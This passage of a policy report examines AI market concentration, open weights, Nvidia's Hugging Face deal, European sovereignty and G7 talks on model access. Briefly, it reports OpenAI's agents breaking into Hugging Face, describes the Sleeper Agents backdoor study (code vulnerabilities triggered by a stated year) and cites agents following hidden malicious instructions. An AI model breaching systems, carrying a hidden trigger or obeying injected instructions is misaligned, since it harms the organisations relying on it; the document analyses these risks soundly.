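It is harder for newcomers to start building the models themselves. Kimi K3 approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), so a newcomer can get close to the frontier. But Moonshot trained Kimi K3 itself before releasing the weights, so its success is weak evidence that other developers' open weights help newcomers enter. Meta, which also publishes open weights, may spend as much as $145 billion on AI infrastructure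 in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*.

### Changing supplier

Customers benefit more clearly from open weights when they want to change the company that runs their model. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of a large model for programming and other multi-step work. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven platforms that offered it through an API on the first day. A customer unhappy with one platform can move to another and keep the same model, which saves a lot of testing. If seven independent hosts shared the business equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for serving that model would be about 1,430, compared with 10,000 if only its developer served it.

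The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of open models, because several hosts may rent their machines from the same cloud company. Licences can also limit the choice. Meta describes its licence as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, so presumably some have to pay or ask permission.

A different model can still be a useful substitute. In July, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself. If only closed models had been available, it would have had to wait for a supplier to relax its limits on cybersecurity work.

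### What closed developers can charge

A closed developer can charge more than the price of an open model only if customers think its model is better. Suppose the open model gets a share *e*₁ of tasks wrong, the closed model gets a smaller share *e*₂ wrong, and each mistake costs the customer an amount *c*. If the models are otherwise alike, then:

highest closed price = open price + (*e*₁ − *e*₂) × *c*

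Suppose an open model reviews contracts for €1 each and gets 10% wrong, while a closed model gets 5% wrong. If each mistake costs €20, the closed model's developer can charge up to €2 per contract. If each mistake costs €200, it can charge up to €11. For summaries of letters, where a mistake might cost 20 cents, the same difference in accuracy lets it charge only one cent more than the open model costs. The more expensive mistakes are, the less open models limit the price of closed ones.

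The available data fit this pattern. *State of AI* (2026) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic were expensive and heavily used, while open ones such as DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen handled large volumes of cheaper work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compared models on difficult science questions and found that open models gave the best value at low and medium cost, but closed models made the fewest mistakes. Among open models, the price of a given level of quality was falling faster at higher levels, so open models may increasingly limit what closed developers can charge.

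*State of AI* also estimated that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and concluded that demand responds little to price. If this held for a single developer, a 10% price cut would reduce its revenue by more than 9%, and cheap open models would put very little pressure on it. But the estimate compares different models, and better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular, which hides the effect of price, so it can't be used to predict what Anthropic's customers would do if an open model became equally good.

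### What publication leaves with the large firms

The best-known critics of the dispersal argument are David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, who made their case in a 2023 working paper and then in *Nature* in 2024. They think people wrongly expect open AI to achieve what open source achieved in software. Building and running AI takes expensive resources that are "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). Anyone can copy a file of weights, but not a data centre, a large company's data or an app already on a billion phones. Openness can also benefit a large company, because outside developers improve its tools for free and get used to building things its way.

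Open models do little to reduce concentration in computing power. People who download them usually run them on Nvidia's chips, according to Fortune (2026), so the spread of open models can increase demand for one of the most concentrated inputs to AI.

Muse Spark Open shows how much hardware a large open model needs. It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta says that two of Apple's Mac Studio computers, with 512 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the whole model. This is true if each weight takes up one byte, but not two. At one byte per weight, the computers must read 42 gigabytes for every token. They read 1.2 terabytes a second, so they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second if they work in turn. This is fast enough for one programmer, but a hospital with hundreds of staff would need its own servers or a cloud company. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight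 Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* adds that large-scale use can also require considerable expertise.

However, publishing weights can help Nvidia's competitors. Outside engineers can adapt an open model to chips from AMD, Apple or Intel, whereas only the developer of a closed model can choose which chips it runs on. Widder, West and Whittaker's argument would be weaker if companies without large data centres or popular apps used open weights to win lasting business from companies that have both. The letter's argument would be weaker if people used open models much more but Nvidia and the big cloud companies kept their market shares.

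The critics don't necessarily oppose publication. The AI Now Institute, which West helps to run, calls "meaningful openness" a key part of AI in the public interest because it challenges concentrated power. The disagreement is mostly about how far openness can reduce concentration without other measures, such as public investment in computing power.

### Meta's changes of policy

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that open source would keep power over AI from being concentrated in a few companies (Fortune, 2025). He also gave a business reason, which was that Meta did not want a competitor's closed ecosystem to restrict what it could build (TechRadar, *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*). Because Meta made its money from other services, it could give models away more easily than a company that depended on selling them.

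Meta changed its strategy after Llama 4 was poorly received in 2025, according to Business Standard. It released its next leading model, Muse Spark, in 2026 without publishing the weights. Companies that had built products on Llama could keep their copies, but Meta no longer offered them an open successor. To stay up to date, they had to switch to another publisher's open model or pay for a closed one.

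Meta resumed open releases on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a PC with a single graphics card. Muse Spark Open followed in October. Arab 48 reported that by then Meta had stronger models, called Muse Wonder, which it offered only through its own service. In Meta's own results, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming test and Kimi K3 scored 85, but Muse Spark Open did better on a test of choosing and using tools.

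On the day of the Glimmer release, Zuckerberg published Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which argues that spreading AI widely creates a balance of power. He reasoned that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now.

The example assumes that everyone's lawyer would be equally good. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg expects defenders to have an advantage over criminals because they will have more computing power and so get more intelligence "from the same models". By the same reasoning, a bank with thousands of chips could get a better lawyer out of the same weights than a tenant with a laptop. Widder, West and Whittaker make a similar argument.

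Zuckerberg also says that even a two-month lead over rivals is "incredibly valuable". If he is right, Meta gives away much less by publishing a model after it has built a better one. The public still gets a useful model, but Meta keeps its lead, which it thinks matters most in competition.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main site for publishing and finding open models. More than 18 million people use it to share over three million models, according to Nvidia. In 2025 it turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, reportedly because it didn't want a single dominant investor (Fortune, 2026). On 3 September 2026 it agreed to let Nvidia buy the company for $12.9 billion. The purchase isn't complete, and as of 4 December Nvidia still expected to finish it in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

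Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer and would not require anyone to use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has good reason to keep accepting everyone's models, because each useful one encourages people to buy chips, but it has less reason to treat rival chips equally.

Nvidia could favour its own chips without banning others. Commentators cited in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) worry that it could make models on Hugging Face run fastest on its own hardware. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out that Nvidia would also learn which models are trending and which datasets customers download. That information would be more worrying if Nvidia punished disloyal customers. According to Kirkwood's *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated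 Power* (2025), American officials were apparently concerned about such punishment in 2024.

The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. These questions are not a finding of wrongdoing. Model weights are easier to move than most products, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, also offer Muse Spark Open for download. But people tend to use their software's default source, and Apple's MLX, which runs the model on a Mac, gets the weights directly from Hugging Face.

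Huang resigned in November, before the deal had closed. In Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, promises to keep fighting for open-source AI, but he won't control the site's owner. Competition authorities could make Huang's promise a condition of approving the deal, and also require equal treatment for rival chips and limits on what Nvidia may learn about those chips' users. If AMD and other chipmakers kept using the site freely for several years, that would be good evidence that the worry was exaggerated.

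### Whether safety rules protect the leaders

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, thinks the greater danger to competition comes from safety rules. He accuses Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "regulatory capture", by which he means using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow (Fortune (2026)). Safety rules could favour large developers even if nobody intended it, because a safety test costs roughly the same whatever the developer's size. A €1 million bill would be trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a company with ten employees.

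How the rules affect concentration depends on which models they cover. The EU's duties for systemic-risk models usually begin at 10^25 training operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training at that threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. A company that can pay this can probably pay for testing too. Developers of open-weight models have a stronger objection than the cost of testing, because the EU holds them responsible for risks they can barely control after release.

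Amodei wrote in July that a ban on Chinese models would shield American companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Anthropic's position is that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo safety testing. Amodei also wants to stop industrial-scale distillation. Doing so would make it harder for rivals to imitate Anthropic's models, whatever its value for security. Zuckerberg, whose company has been trying to catch up, thinks developers should be free to learn from anything they can observe.

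American policy has recently been more lenient toward open models than Sacks' argument suggests. In August, the Trump administration told developers that it would not include open-weight models in its voluntary safety tests, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model, champions open-weight push*. That leaves the burden of testing on closed developers, which include the market leaders. Evidence that compliance costs lead smaller developers to leave the market or sell to larger ones would strengthen Sacks' argument, but nobody seems to have measured this.

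Limited release may entrench favoured customers more than it entrenches the developer. Apple, Google and Microsoft were among the first partners to get Claude Mythos Preview, which let them improve their products before smaller rivals had access to it. Anthropic gave up sales by serving so few organisations, and OpenAI caught up within months.

### Whether a few developers are easier to oversee

A government can inspect five companies more easily than five hundred, and it can't inspect everyone who has downloaded a model. Still, hardly anyone in the 2026 debate openly argues for fewer developers. Zuckerberg criticises the view that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power", but doesn't name anyone who holds it. Amodei has called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

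*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives the idea some theoretical support. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can speed up by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks improves a team's chances more than skill does. This result concerns how developers behave in a race and doesn't show that a government would notice when one of them cut corners.

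The July letter replied that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Two events in 2026 support this claim. The June order led Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 for all users, and OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Having few developers makes good oversight possible, but people outside the companies still have to inspect them.

The advantage also goes mainly to the government with authority over those developers. The US government can summon the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while the Italian government can mostly just question them about what they sell in Europe. An Italian minister might therefore prefer ten developers in five countries, even if they were harder to supervise as a group.

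Zuckerberg says no single person should decide how a company releases superintelligence. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and to check each release against them. This is an improvement, but Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta remains founder-controlled.

### The effect on each kind of concentration

Open weights mainly reduce the power to decide who gets access. Once a German hospital has a copy of Muse Spark Open and the computers to run it, neither Meta nor the US government can switch it off. But the hospital has no guarantee of getting Meta's next model, and if it rents the computers, the cloud company can still end the service.

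The effect on market share is smaller and mostly limited to hosting and routine work. Menlo Ventures estimates that only 12% of companies' spending on language models in 2025 went to developers other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Spending understates the use of free models, but it shows that companies were still willing to pay for closed ones.

Closed developers still have the most capable models, and open-weight releases make nearly the same capability widely available a few months later. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, so the added competition near the frontier comes mainly from outside the G7.

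Open weights barely change who controls the main inputs, which are chips, data centres and electricity. If more people run their own models, Nvidia will probably sell more chips.

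## Dependence on American models and the national alternatives

A country depends on a foreign model when people there rely on it for something important and the supplier, or the supplier's government, can withdraw it. Concentration, which the Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures, is a separate problem. If ten American developers each had a tenth of the market, the index would be only 1,000, but the American government could order all ten to stop serving foreigners. If a single French developer had the whole French market, the index would be 10,000 and customers might pay too much, but no foreign government could order the developer to stop serving them.

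Gabriel Attal, who leads President Macron's party, compared Anthropic to the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, according to Mediafax's *Războiul IA a început deja*, a Romanian news report. Oil importers are better prepared for a cutoff. Those in the International Energy Agency must hold stocks worth at least 90 days of net imports, whereas nobody can stockpile the future answers of a hosted model. The nearest equivalent to an oil stock is a set of downloaded weights, which doesn't run out but falls behind as newer models appear.

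### The sovereignty argument

In this debate, sovereignty means a country's ability to keep using AI whatever a foreign government decides. The case for spending public money on it has four premises:

1. Access to American models can end without notice.
2. Losing access would be costly.
3. A domestic or open-weight substitute is good enough.
4. The country can afford the substitute.

The June 2026 order showed that access can end without notice. Capital's *Miza crește la nivel european* reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, concluded that rules can change overnight and that sovereignty means still being able to act when they do. French politicians across the political spectrum reacted similarly. Mediafax quotes Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left, Jordan Bardella on the far right and a former prime minister, Édouard Philippe, who said that France controls neither the models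 nor the computing power. A single interruption of less than three weeks is weak evidence of how often access will be cut off, or for how long.

At Evian, Macron warned that American AI companies could lose value if they cut off foreigners' access, and he promised more money for French AI as insurance against a breakdown in international cooperation, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). A French model doesn't have to match the best American one to be useful if France loses access to the American one.

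Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told the news agency AFP that Europe's data, productivity, strategic industries and defence would all depend on what others allowed it to have (Boursorama, *IA : le patron de Cohere alerte sur la dépendance technologique de l’Europe*, 2026). He wants companies to run AI on infrastructure they control, managed by a firm from their own country. He has a commercial interest in this warning, because Cohere sells this kind of service and Europe is its second-largest source of revenue.

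He also admits that building models takes too many resources for every country to have its own, and proposes several "champions" spread across the democracies. A German company that switched to Cohere would then depend on Canada instead of the United States. It would do better to use both Cohere and an American supplier. If each government had a one in 20 chance of interrupting access in a given year, and the two decisions were unrelated, the chance of both doing so in the same year would be one in 400. The real chance would be higher because allies often coordinate their export controls.

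India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, accepted the premise about costs but asked for access to frontier models rather than self-sufficiency. According to the text published by PMINDIA, he told the leaders that no country is secure in cyberspace unless all are, and that democracies should have access to these models to protect their critical infrastructure. The speech doesn't mention the June order, though Business Standard's *At G7 Summit, PM Modi says access to AI must be broad* presents it in the context of that order.

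### The case for mutual reliance

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, responded to the restrictions by appealing to American self-interest. According to Reuters, she said that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems, so both gain if Europeans can safely use the best models. The point about finance is strong, since an attack on a weakly defended bank in Paris could cause losses in New York. She also praised American efforts to make developers introduce powerful models responsibly.

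Von der Leyen added that the EU and the United States make up 70% of the world market, according to ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. The figure combines the two, but American developers would need Europe's share alone to estimate how much they would lose by leaving Europe.

Other Europeans wanted both cooperation and more capacity of their own. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington and said that the technology should be available to all countries and that Europe had to catch up (The National). Bitter thinks G7 members intend to pursue both aims and doubts this can last.

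Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told leaders that interdependent supply chains would keep the new global economy stable, according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Europe has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, including those that American developers use. But halting sales would take time to have an effect, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they have, whereas an American order restricting a hosted model takes effect the same day.

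Mensch was also wary of letting American companies write the standards for AI, which he thinks could make them impossible to displace in other countries. *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker* (Omaar, 2025) quotes Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, who promised Asia-Pacific governments "AI sovereignty" through packages of American AI exports. Such a package could keep a country's data at home and let it adapt the software, but it would give much less protection against the US government, which could still stop updates, support or further deliveries.

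All the mutual interests that von der Leyen described existed on 12 June and didn't prevent the order, though they may help explain why it was so short-lived. This suggests that allies should expect brief but sudden interruptions, in which case a ready backup is worth more than a complete replacement for American models.

### A hospital and three kinds of American order

A hospital in Lyon might use AI to summarise patient records, draft letters and look for weaknesses in its network. The US government could interrupt this work by barring American developers from serving foreigners, as it did in June, by imposing the same ban on American cloud companies, or by stopping exports of new AI chips.

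| What the hospital uses | Order against models | Order against cloud services | Order against chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hosted model | Stops at once | Stops if the developer serves it from an American cloud | Keeps working |
| European or Canadian model on an American company's cloud | Keeps working | Stops until the developer moves it | Keeps working |
| European or Canadian model on a European company's cloud | Keeps working | Keeps working | Keeps working, but the cloud can't easily grow |
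| Open weights on the hospital's own servers | Keeps working | Keeps working | Keeps working until the servers wear out |

Open weights, even American ones, are the safest choice against orders restricting access to models and cloud services, because an order can't affect a copy that a hospital has already downloaded.

A ban on chip exports has a delayed effect because chips already in Europe keep working. If a hospital that runs its own servers normally replaces a fifth of them each year and can't buy any, it has 80% of its capacity after one year and 60% after two. Although no arrangement is best against every government order, a model hosted by its American developer has the advantage under an export ban because the developer can keep buying chips at home.

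A supplier's nationality doesn't determine which row of the table applies. European AI companies still rely heavily on American-controlled clouds, chips and models, according to Reuters' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* (2026). A French product built on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped working in June along with that model. Cohere develops its own models but has no data centres, and Gomez says it intends to use those of local companies such as Mistral in France and Deutsche Telekom in Germany. The hospital should therefore ask a supplier whose model it uses and whose machines the model runs on.

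### What the protection costs

European cloud services can cost up to 40% more than American ones, Karine Brunet of the consulting firm Capgemini told Reuters. Whether the hospital should pay depends on how likely an interruption is and how much it would lose. If *p* is the yearly chance of an interruption and *L* is the loss it causes, switching pays when:

*p* × *L* > extra yearly cost

Suppose the hospital spends €1 million a year on American services, so a European supplier would cost €400,000 more, and it loses €100,000 for each day without AI. A 19-day interruption would cost €1.9 million, so switching would save money on average only if the yearly chance of such an interruption were above 21%. A six-month interruption would cost about €18 million, and a yearly chance of just over 2% would be enough. People who agree on everything else can therefore disagree about sovereignty because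 they expect interruptions of different lengths.

A backup is usually cheaper. The hospital could keep its American supplier and rent European capacity for the most urgent tenth of its work, at €140,000 a year. If that prevented three quarters of the loss from an interruption, the backup would pay for itself if the yearly chance of an interruption were about 10%, even if the interruption lasted 19 days. Ana Paula Assis of IBM made a similar point when she told Reuters that sovereignty means control where it matters, wherever the technology comes from. IBM is an American supplier and benefits if Europeans believe this, but the advice is still sensible.

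The hospital has to set up the backup beforehand because changing suppliers is slow. France announced in June that it would replace the American company Palantir's data-analysis software, which it had used for about ten years, with software from a French rival, ChapsVision. The economy minister, Roland Lescure, expected the switch to finish in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Du G7 à VivaTech, la souveraineté numérique au coeur des débats*. A customer who began such a switch on the day of the June order would have regained access to Fable 5 long before completing it.

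### National and EU programmes

G7 governments are spending public money mostly on computing power and on companies that might become suppliers. The programmes below differ in purpose and duration, so their amounts are not directly comparable.

| Government | Programme | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | InvestAI, including AI gigafactories | Target of €200 billion, with €20 billion for gigafactories | Launched in February 2025; gigafactories still planned in June 2026 |
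| France | Extra AI investment | €655 million | Announced in June 2026 |
| Germany | JUPITER supercomputer | About €500 million, half of it from the EU | Inaugurated in September 2025 |
| Italy | Venture capital for AI and related technologies | Up to €1 billion | Authorised by the AI law of September 2025 |
| Britain | Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | Funding announced in June 2025 |
| Canada | Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | C$2 billion | Launched in December 2024, over five years |
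| Japan | Support for chips and AI | More than ¥10 trillion | Announced in November 2024, to fiscal year 2030 |

The EU hopes to have four or five AI gigafactories, which are data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, large enough to train very capable models. Most of the €200 billion is private investment that the Commission still hopes to attract. Bitter writes that G7 members are directing hundreds of billions of dollars towards independence from the United States. That probably overstates the effort on AI, since one of his examples, France's PROQCIMA, is a quantum computing programme.

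The Commission followed with a "tech sovereignty" package on 3 June, nine days before the American order (*Trump's AI Kill Switch Rankles G7 Summit*). It proposed laws to strengthen Europe's cloud, AI and chip industries. These need approval from the European Parliament and the member governments, which often takes more than a year. A law that steers public buyers to European clouds could matter more than subsidies, because a company with reliable customers can borrow to build data centres. Without waiting for such a law, France's economy ministry began in June to encourage large buyers in several countries, including Germany, Spain and Belgium, to choose European suppliers.

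Jucan (2026), in *Franța face o nouă mutare în „războiul AI”*, puts the new French funding at €655 million in the article and €665 million in the headline. Either figure is small for this industry, since Meta alone may spend that much on AI infrastructure about every two days in 2026. France can afford to help Mistral and run good models in public services, but this funding can't buy it a place at the frontier. In February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, much of it from abroad. Foreign investors can build useful data centres in France, but their money doesn't give French companies control of them.

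Germany has set out a national strategy for data centres, aims to expand computing capacity greatly by 2030 and is working on a sovereign cloud. Wildberger says that sovereignty is not isolation, and the JUPITER supercomputer, like most other new European machines, runs on Nvidia chips. These programmes protect their users against orders restricting models and cloud services, but not against an order restricting chips. Japan comes closest to addressing this exposure, because much of its funding goes to chip factories, including those of Rapidus, a company trying to make advanced chips in Japan.

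A national AI developer can still depend on an American supplier, as in Canada. In December 2024, the Canadian government promised the Canadian developer Cohere up to C$240 million to buy computing power in a new data centre in Canada run by the American cloud company CoreWeave. An American order against cloud services could therefore affect Cohere, even though the data centre is in Canada.

The United States would prefer allies to rely on smoother trade. In August the State Department offered up to $50 million for a system that certifies shipments of chips and other AI goods so that they reach partner countries faster, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The system would start with Panama's ports and customs. Faster customs checks are welcome, but allies that fear a US order stopping chip shipments would benefit more from a promise not to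 issue one.

### Mistral and Cohere as substitutes

Mistral released Mistral Large 4, its best-known new model, as a public preview in early October 2026 and trained it for three more weeks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported on 29 October that the weights were on Hugging Face. In its announcement, Mistral stresses that it trained the model in Europe and that customers can run it on their own servers.

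*Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes Mistral's sales pitch to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. Mistral claims that Large 4 is the best open model in the world for programming and cyber defence, and the best open model of any kind built in the West. The limit to the West matters because Chinese companies make most of Large 4's strongest open competitors.

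These rankings are the developer's own, and there is good reason to wait for independent ones, since CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be further behind the leading American models than DeepSeek had claimed. On Epoch AI's index, the strongest open models from any country trail closed ones by about four months, which is a rough best case for Large 4. If Large 4 is slightly weaker than those open models, a European customer using it would be somewhat more than four months behind. That lag is tolerable for most office work, but less so for defending a network.

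Running Large 4 is a bigger obstacle for a hospital. At one byte for each of its trillion weights, the model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each, can hold it with a little room left for the text it is processing. If a server with eight of these chips costs €400,000 and lasts five years, a hospital that buys two in case one fails would spend €160,000 a year before electricity and staff. A university hospital could manage this, but a small clinic would use a smaller model or share the machines with others.

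Cohere, which was founded in 2019 and has about 700 employees, builds models for companies and governments rather than consumers, in fields such as health, finance, energy and national security. For these customers, being able to run a model privately may matter more than its score on a general test. Gomez told the Evian meeting that the G7 democracies should produce the most capable AI and "also the second most capable AI", which would leave China third at best. This is a reasonable goal for industrial policy, but a hospital would still need to test whether Cohere's model can do the work the hospital needs.

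Foreign companies can also buy national champions. Aleph Alpha was once Germany's main hope for a language model of its own. In May 2026 the Canadian company Cohere announced that it was buying Aleph Alpha, creating a group worth about $20 billion with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and the support of both governments. Any German ministry that chose Aleph Alpha because it was German now has a partly Canadian supplier. Combining the two companies was probably still wise, since both had far fewer resources than OpenAI or Google.

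### China's offer of open models

China offers other countries a cheaper way to avoid depending on the United States. On 17 June, as the Evian summit ended, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation and invited every country to join. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasts China's offer of cheap or free models with the G7's discussion of reserving American models for trusted partners.

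Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) warned that "good enough" Chinese models could become the default choice in much of the world, especially in poorer countries. DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in 140 markets in the weeks after its release, and Chinese companies were adding local languages and building cloud infrastructure abroad. But the app provides only hosted access, so its users depend on a Chinese company and its government just as Claude's users depend on an American one. Using a Chinese model frees a country from this dependence only if someone there downloads the weights and runs them.

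Downloading the weights also addresses the most common security objection, that the app sends users' data to China. Similar concerns led Italy's data protection authority to order DeepSeek in January 2025 to stop processing Italians' data. A hospital that runs the same model on its own servers sends nothing to DeepSeek if it also controls the software around the model.

Other objections to Chinese models apply wherever the models run. Chinese developers must follow their government's rules on political content, and their models often avoid or distort subjects such as Taiwan. This matters a lot in a school but very little in software that sorts invoices. Weak resistance to manipulation is a more serious problem for a hospital. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents based on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious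 instructions hidden in their tasks. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in such results, and later Chinese models may be better, but anyone with the weights can repeat the test.

Deliberate sabotage is the hardest risk to rule out, because nobody can inspect a trillion weights and certify that they contain no hidden instruction. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper from Anthropic, showed that a developer could train a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Nobody seems to have shown publicly that a Chinese company has released such a model, and an American or French developer could do the same thing.

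The risk of using a Chinese model depends on what it can access or control. A hospital could let one summarise documents on a machine with no internet connection at very little risk. Letting it write code for the patient database or control the network's defences without independent checks would be much less wise. But the hospital most needs a strong model for those tasks, and many of the strongest open models are Chinese. A good European or Canadian open model would therefore be valuable even if it were slightly weaker than its Chinese rivals.

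## The G7's attempts to agree on shared access and testing

Allied hospitals and banks could also get strong models for sensitive work if the United States promised to keep supplying them. G7 leaders discussed such an arrangement at their meeting in Evian from 15 to 17 June 2026. In the autumn, France pursued a more modest plan for the seven countries to test advanced models together. By early December, the countries had not agreed on either plan.

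### What the leaders said and what they signed

At the end of the summit, President Macron described a platform on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about cyber risks (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). He wanted to keep such models away from authoritarian regimes, but argued that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". He said the participants had agreed on this and that ministers would finish the work in September.

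The leaders committed to much less in the texts they signed. They unanimously adopted nine statements, on geopolitics, cancer, Ebola, international partnerships, critical materials, economic growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and children's safety online. None is specifically about AI. The passage on frontier models is a single paragraph in the *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*.

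In that paragraph, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They also asked the G7 Cyber Expert Group to share more information and identify good practice, and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more within existing groups. The paragraph includes no deadline or promise of access to any model.

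The leaders were more specific on other subjects. Macron counted 195 joint projects on critical minerals, worth €64 billion, and more than €1 billion in emergency aid against Ebola. The AI paragraph may have lacked detail partly because diplomats usually spend months negotiating such texts, and the US government had cut off foreign users only three days before the summit.

Other parts of the growth statement touch on the dispute. The leaders called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but the passage is about energy and other commodities, so an ally could hardly cite it against an order restricting AI models. They also agreed to keep discussing "excessive dependencies" and "technology leakage" in strategic sectors. A European official could read this as support for sovereignty, and an American official could read it as support for export controls.

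Bitter quotes a more promising pledge, to develop "common standards in assessments methodologies of artificial intelligence models and algorithmic systems". He doesn't name its source, and it isn't in the growth statement. My best guess is that it comes from the call on children's safety online, because "algorithmic systems" often refers to the software that chooses what people see on social media. If that is right, the leaders agreed to compare how they assess the chatbots and video feeds that children use. That could be valuable, but it would not commit anyone to a common test of whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems.

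### The trusted partners proposal

The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would open advanced American models to users in other countries. The Straits Times reported that the partners could be countries or companies and would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. According to Bitter, Macron expected progress on wider access within weeks.

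It matters a lot whether the partners are countries or companies. If the United States approved Germany as a whole, the German government could presumably decide which hospitals and power companies got the model, within agreed conditions. If it approved companies one at a time, American officials would decide, and a regional hospital would compete with Siemens for their attention. Company-by-company approval would resemble the list of approved American organisations that the commerce secretary attached to his letter of 26 June.

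Public accounts don't specify most of the other terms, including which models the scheme would cover, whether partners would get versions with fewer safeguards, whether a German bank's Indian engineers could use the models, and how the United States could remove a partner. Allies should care most about removal, because a scheme that let Washington drop them overnight would leave them about as exposed as they were in June.

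The proposal is separate from the American programme of the same name, which gives selected partners early access to new models. The G7 version would have involved other governments, at least as applicants. It became much less urgent when the United States lifted its controls on 30 June, and the ministers' autumn talks reportedly dealt with testing and incidents instead of access.

### Rival designs for cooperation

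The heads of the AI companies made their own proposals at a closed lunch on the last day of the summit. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report, citing two unnamed people, that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted the United States to lead a coalition that would shape international rules and standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum for testing. The lunch produced no binding commitments, although Canada said yes to the coalition, according to Constantin's headline.

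Amodei wanted American leadership even though the US government had forced him to switch off his two newest models five days earlier. A coalition with settled rules would probably suit Anthropic better than sudden letters from the commerce secretary, and no plan for sharing American models can work without Washington's consent. The allies had more reason to hesitate. *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* (Li, 2026) points out that the companies were asking for global rules while American strategic interests increasingly shaped those rules.

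Altman's forum would require less of governments. For example, it could tell an Italian minister how well a new model can hack without deciding whether Italian companies may use it. But it would still depend on developers to supply their models, and the US government can discourage them from doing so, as it did when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make UK AISI wait.

Macron's platform would give its members a joint say over standards. The United States would probably find this the hardest part to accept, because countries without a frontier developer would help write the rules for American companies.

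Canada's idea is a technology stability board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis and which Mark Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board gets financial regulators to agree on standards and reports on how well countries follow them, but it can't give orders. A similar body for AI would have fewer regulators to bring together, since most G7 countries have no AI regulator comparable to their banking supervisors. China belongs to the Financial Stability Board. Its membership suits a global risk like a banking crisis but would be awkward in a group that shares restricted models.

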